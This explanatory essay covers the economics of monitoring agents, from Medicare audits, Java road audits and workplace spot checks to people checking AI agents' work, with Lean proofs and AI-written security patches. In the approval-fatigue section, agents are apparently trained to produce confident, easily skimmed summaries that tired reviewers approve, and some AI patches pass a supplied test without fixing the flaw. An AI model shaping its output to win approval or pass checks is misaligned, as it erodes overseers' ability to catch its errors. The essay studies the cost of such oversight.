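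Shi suggests that many of the unnecessary admissions were mistakes that hospitals had found cheaper to ignore than to correct. Once the audits began, more hospitals bought software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules and indicates whether admission is necessary. The full drop in admissions took about two years, whereas other researchers have found that spending drops almost immediately when the government cracks down on fraud. Admissions also stayed low after Medicare scaled back the audits in 2014. Hospitals still had the software, although they may also have worried about future audits, since the firms could review claims up to three years old.

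The programme looks like less of a bargain once the hospitals' own costs are counted. They spent $178–218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, or about $5 for every dollar that Medicare spent on audits. Medicare saved between $4 and $5 for every dollar that it and the hospitals spent in total. Most of the hospitals' spending came in a single burst in 2011, which suggests that it went more on software and staff training than on answering auditors' letters. Some of Medicare's saving was profit that hospitals lost, so society gained less than Medicare did.

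The savings would be worth little if hospitals had turned away patients who needed a bed. A 2013 rule change allowed Shi to test this. It barred auditors from calling a stay unnecessary if the patient's time in hospital included two midnights. A patient who arrived at 11 p.m. passed the second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrived at 1 a.m. had to stay for 47, so similar patients could carry very different risks of an audit.

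In Florida, hospitals became slightly less likely to admit emergency patients who arrived just after midnight, and usually kept them under observation instead. For patients of middling severity, the chance of admission fell by as much as a quarter, but they were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. That is reassuring, but return visits are a crude measure of health, and the records did not include deaths. Patients under observation also still have nurses nearby.

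### Road building in Java

Hospitals have staff who can respond to audits by improving their procedures. In *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), the agents were small teams of villagers, and the main problem was theft. Each of 608 villages in Java was about to use a government grant to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, at an average cost of about $8,900. A dishonest team could claim to have bought more rock than it used, or bill the government for work that villagers had done for free.

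Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. Before construction began, Olken told 283 randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly check theirs. When the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Because some sand and gravel always disappears during construction, he also built four short test roads, where he knew nobody had stolen anything, to see how much material the engineers would fail to find.

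In villages with the normal risk of an audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the losses, since the engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already received an early visit from the auditors did no better than those still waiting for one.

An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken estimated a net benefit of about $245 per village after also counting the longer life of a properly built road, the officials' lost income and the cost of raising taxes. He thought auditing a quarter or a half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for much less money.

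Every village in the audit group knew that the auditors were coming, but almost a fifth of the money still disappeared because certain inspection did not make punishment certain. In the deterrence condition, *p* had risen to one while *q* and *F* remained low. The auditors reported something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly faults in procedure, such as missing receipts or an irregular tender. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so the main threat was embarrassment at a public meeting or defeat at the next election. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimated that certain audits would reduce the missing share to about 6%.

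Some officials may have found another way to profit. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, compared with an average of 30% for all households. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Olken considered whether officials facing an audit simply wanted workers they could rely on. If so, they should also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, but there was no clear increase. He regarded the evidence of favouritism as only suggestive, but the pattern resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of work that nobody measures.

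### What the checkers needed to know

Medicare's audit firms could review claims without a second doctor for every case. Software flagged a claim, then a medical professional, usually a nurse or a medical coder, read the patient's file. A nurse may know less than the doctor who admitted the patient, but can still check whether the file meets Medicare's written rules. In 2011, 57% of these reviews found no error, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much and 6% found that it had paid too little.

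The firms kept 9–12.5% of the money they reclaimed, after any appeals. Medicare therefore paid nothing for a fruitless review, but the commission gave the firms a reason to call doubtful stays unnecessary. Many hospitals appealed, and Medicare eventually offered to return part of the money to those that withdrew their appeals. The commission also gave the firms no reason to look for patients whom a hospital had wrongly sent home.

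In the Java audits, the auditors' scores for paperwork were a useful clue to theft, because villages with better scores had less money missing. But a missing receipt does not prove theft. A core sample comes closer to proving it, but an engineer has to dig up the road to take one. Even the cheaper audit cost almost 4% of the average project.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking. In some villages, he had hundreds of invitations delivered before the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. About 15 more people came to each meeting, an increase of roughly 40%, but the share of money missing fell by only two or three percentage points, which could have been chance. The invitations substantially reduced the theft of wages, but not of materials, which made up most of the budget.

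Olken thinks workers came to the meetings to fight for their own pay, while nobody had much personal reason to fight for gravel. He doubted that lack of information was to blame, because villagers' suspicions matched overpricing of materials better than missing wages. However, their suspicions bore almost no relation to the quantity of materials missing, and nearly all the theft was done by inflating quantities. A worker knows how many days he has worked, but he can't see how much rock lies under a finished road. So the villagers may have lacked information as well as a strong incentive.

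In some villages, the invitation came with an anonymous comment form. These forms reduced missing spending by roughly five to nine percentage points when schoolchildren took them home, but had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out. Comments on the forms handed out by neighbourhood heads were also more favourable, probably because the heads had given them to people who supported the project. Ordinary people can therefore contribute to monitoring if the officials they are checking do not choose who takes part.

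### When a minimum lowers effort

Neither Shi nor Olken measured whether audits made honest people less conscientious. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this with a laboratory game. The agent had 120 points and could give any number to the principal, who received two points for each one given. Giving therefore left the agent with fewer points but raised the pair's total. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum or leave the choice free.

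A minimum of 10 points reduced the average gift from 23 points to 17.5, and a minimum of 5 reduced it from about 25 to 12. Purely selfish agents would have given nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness would always set a minimum. With a minimum of 20, the average gift was similar with and without control, because the rule forced the selfish agents to give enough to make up for what the others withheld. Most of the agents who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk that they saw the control as a sign of distrust.

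Whether a minimum pays depends on the mixture of agents. Suppose that a share *s* of them are selfish and give only the minimum *m*, while the rest would give more but reduce their gifts by *d* if the principal controls them. The minimum raises the average gift if

*sm* > (1 − *s*)*d*.

If *m* is 10 and generous agents give 20 less when controlled, control is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of agents are selfish. If they give 5 less, the threshold is one-third.

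Other laboratories have often found a smaller *d*. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with 476 students and mostly found losses too small to outweigh the benefits of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from different countries as mixed and suggest that a country's institutions may affect how people react to control, though they note that nobody had studied this systematically. The form of control also matters. In a version of the game where the two sides first made an informal agreement, the loss disappeared when the minimum applied to the principal as well as the agent.

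The game also differs from inspection because the principal sets a minimum that prevents the agent from doing badly, but checks nothing and learns nothing about the agent. A surgeon might resent a rule restricting which operations he may perform and still accept a colleague occasionally reading his files. The players were students, who may react to control more or less strongly than surgeons would.

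Evidence from an ordinary labour market is less worrying. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* reports a field experiment, with data from nearly 3,000 households, that found little sign that control had negative effects. The workers responded to generosity, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did. But a conditional reward may feel less insulting than a required minimum, so this does not show that Kosfeld and Falk were wrong about minimums.

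### A call centre that varied its checks

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports the most direct test of how employees respond when monitoring changes. The researchers worked with a company whose employees telephoned people to ask for donations. Employees earned more if they obtained more pledges, so they had a reason to report pledges that nobody had made. To discourage this, the company called back a sample of the supposed donors.

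The researchers varied how many false pledges the company appeared to catch, without telling the employees or their immediate supervisors about the experiment. The company privately kept making enough calls to measure the actual amount of cheating. This avoids a common problem in studies of inspection, where an employer that checks less usually also finds less cheating.

A significant fraction of the employees cheated more when they seemed less likely to be caught, as incentive theorists would predict. But a substantial proportion did not respond to the change at all. Employees who thought the company was generally unfair or uncaring towards them were more inclined to take advantage of weaker checks.

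Treating employees well may make them honest, but employees who cheat also have a reason to tell themselves that their employer deserves it. The company did not randomly treat some employees better than others, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

If monitoring had been suppressing the employees' good faith, some of them should have become more honest when monitoring weakened. Instead, Nagin and colleagues found that some cheated more and the rest stayed the same. These employees had already worked under monitoring for some time, and good faith might recover too slowly for the experiment to detect. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary spot checks do great damage.

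### How much to monitor a mixed group

Some of the call-centre employees behaved as Arrow described and others as the incentive theorists described, which favours partial monitoring. The first few checks deter the people who are easiest to deter, and further checks mostly fall on people who were already behaving well. Olken cites the experiment as substantial evidence of these diminishing returns.

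At a hypothetical hospital, surgeons make 1,000 decisions a year. Each bad decision does $500 of harm. An inspection costs $50 and comes too late to undo the harm. The surgeons responsible for 800 of the decisions always try to decide well and succeed. Those responsible for another 150 decide well only if the hospital inspects at least 10% of decisions, and those responsible for 30 only if it inspects at least half. The last 20 decisions will be bad whatever the hospital does, perhaps because they are honest mistakes.

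| Share of decisions inspected | Bad decisions | Harm | Cost of inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 10% | 50 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| 50% | 20 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| 100% | 20 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |

Inspecting a tenth of the decisions saves the hospital and its patients $70,000. Inspecting half of them prevents another $15,000 of harm but costs another $20,000. Inspecting all of them is wasteful even if no surgeon minds being inspected.

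If surgeons do mind being inspected, the table also shows how much damage to their good faith the hospital could tolerate. Inspecting 10% of decisions saves $70,000, which equals the harm from 140 bad decisions. It would therefore be worthwhile unless it caused the conscientious surgeons to make more than 140 of their 800 decisions badly, or about one in six. That would be a large reaction to an occasional review, but it is possible if the surgeons believe the hospital has singled them out.

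A hospital can probably reduce the resentment without inspecting less. It could review everyone's decisions at the same rate, including those of the head of surgery, which would make the review look less like an accusation. It could also choose the cases by lottery and let surgeons answer any criticism before it counts against them. The laboratory result for minimums that bind both sides gives some support to shared rules, and the call-centre result fits the view that general fairness matters, but neither experiment involved surgeons or tested this set of measures. A hospital could test the measures by introducing the reviews in some departments before others, then comparing the departments on decisions that surgeons had not been told it would examine.

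## Do people keep checking machine agents?

Inspection cannot deter a machine agent the way it can deter a surgeon, so a principal checks the agent's work mainly to correct errors before they do harm. As the agent improves, it makes fewer errors, and at some point there are too few to justify the checks.

### When it pays to stop

Suppose a tax firm uses an AI agent to prepare returns, and each wrong return costs the firm $5,000 in penalties and compensation. An accountant can check a return for $50 and notices 80% of the errors. Let *r* be the agent's error rate, *q* the detection rate, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a check. Checking a return prevents an average loss of *rqL*, so it pays when

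*rqL* > *c*.

Here, that means whenever the agent gets more than 1.25% of returns wrong.

| Agent's error rate | Average loss a check prevents | Does the firm check? | Wrong returns that reach clients | Average cost to the firm per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $160 | Yes | 0.8% | $90 |
| 2% | $80 | Yes | 0.4% | $70 |
| 1% | $40 | No | 1% | $50 |
| 0.3% | $12 | No | 0.3% | $15 |

When the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the firm stops checking, and the share of returns that reach clients with errors rises from 0.4% to 1%. The firm still gains because its average cost per return falls from $70 to $50. Stopping the checks is not careless if the firm bears the whole loss from those errors.

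Often the firm doesn't bear the full loss from an error. If clients bear $3,000 of each loss and the firm bears $2,000, a check at the 2% error rate saves the firm only $32 on average, so it stops checking even though each check would prevent an average of $80 of harm.

Checking a tenth of a surgeon's decisions can improve all of them, but checking a tenth of a machine agent's tax returns corrects errors only in that tenth. If every return is equally risky, the firm should check all of them or none. Real returns differ in risk, so the firm might keep checking the complicated ones after it stops checking the rest.

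The firm also has a reason to keep checking a small sample, because it would otherwise stop learning how good the agent is. Suppose an update to the model raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. The average cost per return would rise to $150 without checks, compared with $80 with them. An accountant who read one return in 20 would add only $2.50 to the average cost, and would find about 12 errors in every 500 returns read, up from about four before the update. But a firm that prepares 1,000 returns a month would need ten months to read 500 at that rate.

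### When the worker decides

In most organisations, the person who decides whether to check the machine is an employee who bears little of the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model such a worker. The worker hands a task to an AI system with probability *d* and then puts effort *s* into verifying the result. In slightly altered notation, let *h* be the worker's own chance of doing the task correctly, *m* the machine's chance, and φ(*s*) the chance that the worker notices a machine error. The chance of success is

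(1 − *d*)*h* + *dm* + *d*(1 − *m*)φ(*s*)*h*.

The three terms cover the three ways to succeed: the worker does the task correctly, the machine does it correctly, or the machine makes an error that the worker notices and fixes by redoing the task. More verification effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns.

The worker weighs the benefit of success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work. For any given amount of checking, this net benefit changes linearly with *d*, so the best choice is to delegate either always or never. The worker therefore does the work by hand, delegates with checks, or delegates without them. A tiny change in the worker's skill or the machine's quality can make the worker switch abruptly from one to another.

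The employer can lose when the worker delegates to the machine, as in this example using numbers from the paper's illustration. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the machine 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The worker finds the task fairly tiring, at a cost of 2 units, and is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. Delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units but saves 2 in effort, for a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 units from the extra failures and saves 0.6 in effort costs, for a net loss of 2.

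Improving the machine can lower the success rate. Suppose a worker finds the task less tiring, so that doing it by hand takes 1 unit of effort. This worker would do it by hand when the machine succeeds 65% of the time. If the machine improves to 70%, the worker would lose only 0.7 units by delegating, less than the effort saved, so the worker hands over the task and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. The effect of delegation also depends on how well the worker can check the machine's work. If the first worker could catch about 59% of the machine's errors with moderate effort, delegation would raise the success rate to about 80%, and both sides would gain.

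Huang and colleagues get this result by assuming only that the worker cares less about failure than the employer does, without assuming laziness or misplaced trust. If the two had the same stakes, giving the worker access to the machine could never hurt the employer. They suggest giving the worker a larger share of the benefit from success, or paying for verification where the employer can observe it. The sudden jumps depend more on the model's assumptions than the conflict of interest does. When they added a cost that rises more and more steeply with the amount of delegation, some workers delegated only part of the work and the change became gradual.

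They also fitted the model to records of doctors reading chest x-rays, using one clinician as an example. The clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's output. The AI alone matched it in 14. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. From these figures, they calculated that the clinician noticed only about 9% of the AI's errors.

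This shows that an organisation could estimate the model's quantities from its own records. Huang and colleagues say that it does not validate the model's causal claims. The detection rate was calculated from a difference of one case, between 14 and 15. The clinician also read the cases both with and without the AI's output, so the records cannot show whether clinicians who were free to choose would delegate when the model implies they should. The model implied that this clinician would do better working without the AI.

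Skipped checks can also hurt people outside the organisation. Hila argues that users come to rely on AI as long as enough of its output satisfies them, and that choices that suit each user can create a prisoners' dilemma that lowers standards for everyone. Suppose that 100 accountants share a library of tax advice written largely by AI agents. Checking an entry costs $50. It saves the accountant who adds the entry $40 and each of the other 99 accountants $1. Nobody checks, although each check would save the group $139. Hila thinks shared norms could prevent this by committing individuals to standards they would not keep alone. In this example, a rule against adding unchecked entries would work if the accountants could enforce it.

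### Recruiters and doctors with faulty advice

These models assume that people know roughly how good the machine is and adjust their effort accordingly. In an early test, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. He gave some of them an algorithm's recommendations and randomly varied how good these were. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each CV and accepted its recommendations more readily than those with the worse one. They also judged the applicants less accurately.

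The models predict the drop in effort. The drop in accuracy may have been worth it to the recruiters, since they saved time, but an employer who wanted good hires would have been better off with the worse algorithm. The recruiters with that algorithm also got better at working with it, perhaps because it gave them more errors to learn from.

Doctors who know about AI's weaknesses can still follow its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of doctors trained in AI, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and was free to consult or reject ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors saw suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, average accuracy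 was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

If the whole gap came from the three cases with faulty suggestions, the errors cut accuracy on those cases by about 23 percentage points. Both groups had AI, so the trial measures the harm from the AI's errors but does not show whether the doctors would have done better without it. The trial also lasted only six cases, too few to show whether doctors check less as they get used to a system.

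An experiment with radiologists comes a little closer to answering that question, because the researchers first gave them a reason to trust the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

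| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct but mattered a great deal when they were wrong, which supports Huang and colleagues' emphasis on the ability to verify. Even so, the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

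The table compares good advice with bad advice, so part of each gap may come from the good advice helping people. But in a study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice left people significantly less accurate than they had been without any. The same review reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. A rational person might do this because checking takes more effort, but they also know least about whether the system is right when its output is hard to check.

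People do not always defer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This result from ordinary practice is evidence against doctors simply copying the chatbot, but it does not show that they were checking it. They might have agreed with it anyway or given it little attention.

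Ignoring a machine can be a mistake too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model apparently got little of the benefit, and today's models are considerably stronger.

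A checker can also spoil correct work, which reduces the value of checking. Suppose the tax firm's accountant still notices 80% of errors but also wrongly changes 1% of the returns that were right. At a 2% error rate, these false corrections cost an average of $49 per return. The net value of a check falls from $80 to $31, and the firm should stop checking.

### Losing the skill to check

Even a diligent checker may get worse with time. Doctors who rely on AI to find abnormalities get less practice at finding them unaided, and a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs that this affects their skill. The study covered four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out possible polyps during colonoscopies. The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system in the three months before or after its introduction.

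Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the clinics had AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of about a fifth in three months seems very fast for the loss of a skill that took years to acquire. The researchers compared two periods without assigning patients at random, so something else may have changed, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the system was off. Lost skill and reduced attention would both be bad for patients, but reduced attention would probably be easier to reverse.

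The doctors in the study were searching for growths themselves, not checking a machine's findings. If checking skill did decline at the same rate, checks could stop being worth their cost. At an error rate of 1.5%, each $50 check by the tax firm's accountant prevents an average loss of $60. If the accountant's detection rate fell from 80% to about 63%, a check would prevent an average loss of only about $47, so the firm would stop checking and the accountant would get even less practice.

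### How much checking happens at work

Agents at Anthropic already produce far more than employees could comfortably read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

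Anthropic's employees have responded with what the report calls "meta-work", which Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, describes as managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. Its share of agent sessions rose from 10% to 22% in six months. These percentages are of sessions, not hours of human attention, and checking is only one part of meta-work. Staff are therefore putting more of their agents' effort into supervision, but they may be reading a smaller share of the output themselves.

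Code quality does not seem to have fallen. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that people deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by humans. This is weaker evidence about errors that nobody noticed, which would be the main worry if people had stopped reading the code.

PyTorchKR also says that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. That figure needs care because, as Neely points out, it includes time when an agent sits idle after its user goes home for the night. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the report doesn't address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Where it does matter, the delay is part of the cost of checking. If holding up the tax agent cost the firm $40 per return, a check would cost $90 in total and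 would no longer pay at a 2% error rate.

An earlier study of Anthropic's engineers suggests that they chose sensibly what to delegate. According to Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*, they were most comfortable delegating tasks that were easy to verify or had low stakes (small *c* or small *L*). But they were also starting to use Claude for harder work, with design and planning rising from 1% to 10% of their use. A flawed design may take much longer to notice than a bug.

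Users were also letting Anthropic's coding agent work longer on its own, though mostly at the extremes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that a typical stretch of work without human intervention lasted about 45 seconds, and that this had hardly changed. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

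Anthropic is an unusual employer because it makes the agents its staff use. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a broader survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on computers. They said they spent 6.4 hours a week giving AI tools background information, supervising them, fixing their errors and switching between them. This was 37% of the time they spent with AI, slightly more than the 36% they spent using it to do actual work.

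Despite all this supervision, 69% of the AI users admitted to passing on AI-generated work that they had not verified, did not fully understand or could not confidently stand behind, and 41% said they sometimes delivered work they could not explain if asked. People can therefore spend a lot of time supervising AI without checking everything it produces, perhaps because getting usable output takes up the time they would otherwise spend checking it.

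These are workers' own estimates. Glean sells software that supplies AI tools with company information, so it has an interest in finding that a lack of such information wastes time. The survey asked each worker about a single period, from December 2025 to January 2026, so it shows that much AI output goes unchecked, but not whether the share is rising.

### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of AI agents is part of the problem, and that supervising an agent gradually destroys the abilities that supervision requires. Many agents ask for permission before they act. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests stops reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The requests are also hard to judge, because the user has to keep track of a long plan, the tools the agent is using and what it has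 already done, often while doing other work.

If 1% of an agent's requests are bad, a user who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 99% of the time, so nobody would notice that the user isn't checking.

Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare occasion when the machine fails. They also suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate agents, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training may favour agents that produce them. Users would then be even less likely to review the work carefully. This loop is plausible but not established, because they do not measure the whole of it.

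They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise while it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Dell'Acqua's recruiters are some evidence for adaptation, since those with the worse algorithm learned to use it better. But that algorithm made frequent errors, and users of a good agent would have fewer to learn from.

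Others expect that better explanations and records of the agent's actions will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they note that people seldom study explanations in detail and that a wrong explanation can mislead them further. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* supports their doubts with evidence that explanations did not consistently reduce undue reliance on AI and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. A better interface also cannot fix a job that requires someone to approve requests all day.

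A more fundamental objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that no agent could be perfect when users want conflicting things. But checking can be a waste of money even when an agent is imperfect, as with the tax firm, which stopped checking at an error rate of 1%.

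Their case is better where a single failure can be disastrous. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's requests to run a certain command would wrongly delete a database worth $1 million. A reviewer who catches 80% of these errors prevents an average loss of $80 per request, so a $50 check is worthwhile. But with so few bad requests to find, the reviewer may get bored. If boredom cuts the detection rate to 30%, each check prevents an average loss of only $30, which is less than the check costs.

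Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep the detection rate up. An agent could ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and group related actions so that the user can judge them as a whole. Users could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the task without AI to stay in practice. Employers could rotate reviewers, and stop setting output targets that reward quick approval. They could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, although this is a form of workplace surveillance and reviewers might learn to wait before clicking.

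The employer could also give reviewers more to find by planting known errors among the requests, as a hospital can do to test its inspectors. If one request in 50 contains a planted error, the database reviewer has about 200 errors to find in every 10,000 requests instead of one. The employer can see from the misses when a reviewer needs rest or more training. But reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and dealing with them takes time. More generally, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less, so a vendor that adds such safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't.

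## Can checking be made cheaper than doing the work?

People skip checks largely because checking takes so much skilled time. At $50 a check, the tax firm stopped reading its AI agent's returns once fewer than 1.25% of them were wrong. At $5 a check, reading them would be worth the cost until fewer than 0.125% were wrong.

Easy checking would also weaken the second step in Arrow's argument, that a principal who lacks a specialist's knowledge can never completely check the specialist's work. Some tasks can be completely checked without that knowledge. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. If more expert work were like this, principals would need to trust specialists much less.

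### Will checking become the bottleneck?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu expect automating a task to get cheaper as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while verifying the result gets more expensive. As agents take on longer and more complex tasks, the results take longer to appear and few people have the expertise to judge them. They think chatbots and image generators found customers early because their output is easy to check. Most people can judge a picture at a glance, for example.

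They expect companies to use their agents' work unchecked and let hidden risks build up, rather than hold the agents back until people can check the work.

The time needed for checking could limit how much AI increases output. If a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to check, each checked report takes 11 hours of staff time. If an AI system then does all the writing, the same staff can produce at most 11 times as many checked reports, however fast the system becomes. To increase output further, they have to check faster or check less.

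The other view is that machines will do the checking too. If a machine cut the hour of checking to six minutes, the limit would rise from 11 times to 110 times. But this helps only if people can rely on the checking machine without checking its work. Mathematicians have come closest to having such a machine.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. People almost always use a computer for this because there are so many steps. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes Lean as the most popular program for the job among mathematicians. It works roughly as follows:

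1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean's programming language.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
3. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step, and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it. A reader who relies on it does not need to follow the argument or consider the author's reputation or effort. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no mathematician can personally verify every result.

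Until recently, writing a proof that Lean or a similar program could check took far more work than reading the original. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 11 days is elapsed time and excludes the cost of the computers. Still, individual mathematicians can now afford to do this. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses AI and Lean to verify his own papers, and gives instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model.

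### What a mathematician still has to read

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person has to check that this statement says what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

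when *n* is 3 or more. It is easy to write a version in Lean that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement. Nobody could then prove it, so this slip would come to light. A slip that made the theorem trivially true would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

Reading a theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but a reader has to check only the 5,600 or so lines, about 2%, that contain the definitions that matter. Only an expert can check them, though, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully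 checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

OpenAI's mathematics release shows both the value of Lean and how easily people can misread it. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

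About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean is designed to catch errors like theirs, since a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the step before. The three make up less than 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, though readers may not have found every error.

The presence of Lean code does not always mean that Lean has checked the main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that come with code, and for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main theorem in these cases.

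Arrow's problem has therefore become smaller in mathematics but has not disappeared. Someone who knows no algebra can be confident that Axiom's theorem is true but may not understand what it means. A patient, by contrast, knows that she wants to get well, but nobody can state "this operation is in her interest" precisely enough for a computer to prove it.

### Software tests

Most software falls between a theorem and an operation in how easily it can be checked. A programmer can write a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Tests are easy to repeat, and the person running them does not have to understand the code. But a program that passes a thousand tests may still fail on an input nobody tried.

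Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises a study by the security company 1Password of AI-written patches for complex security flaws, whose repair involved several files or functions. Only 26% of the patches fully removed the flaw without materially changing how the program behaved. The researchers argued that judging such a patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one, in which case checking saves no work.

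The security firm Trail of Bits disputed the study. It found that some instructions told the AI systems to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the study did not use the systems' highest reasoning settings. It calculated that 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the flaw.

The gap between 26% and 86% arises partly because a patch can pass one test without being correct. It can block the known attack but leave a similar one open, or break something else. Anyone can run the supplied attack against the patched program to see whether it still works, but only someone who knows the program can find out whether the patch is completely correct.

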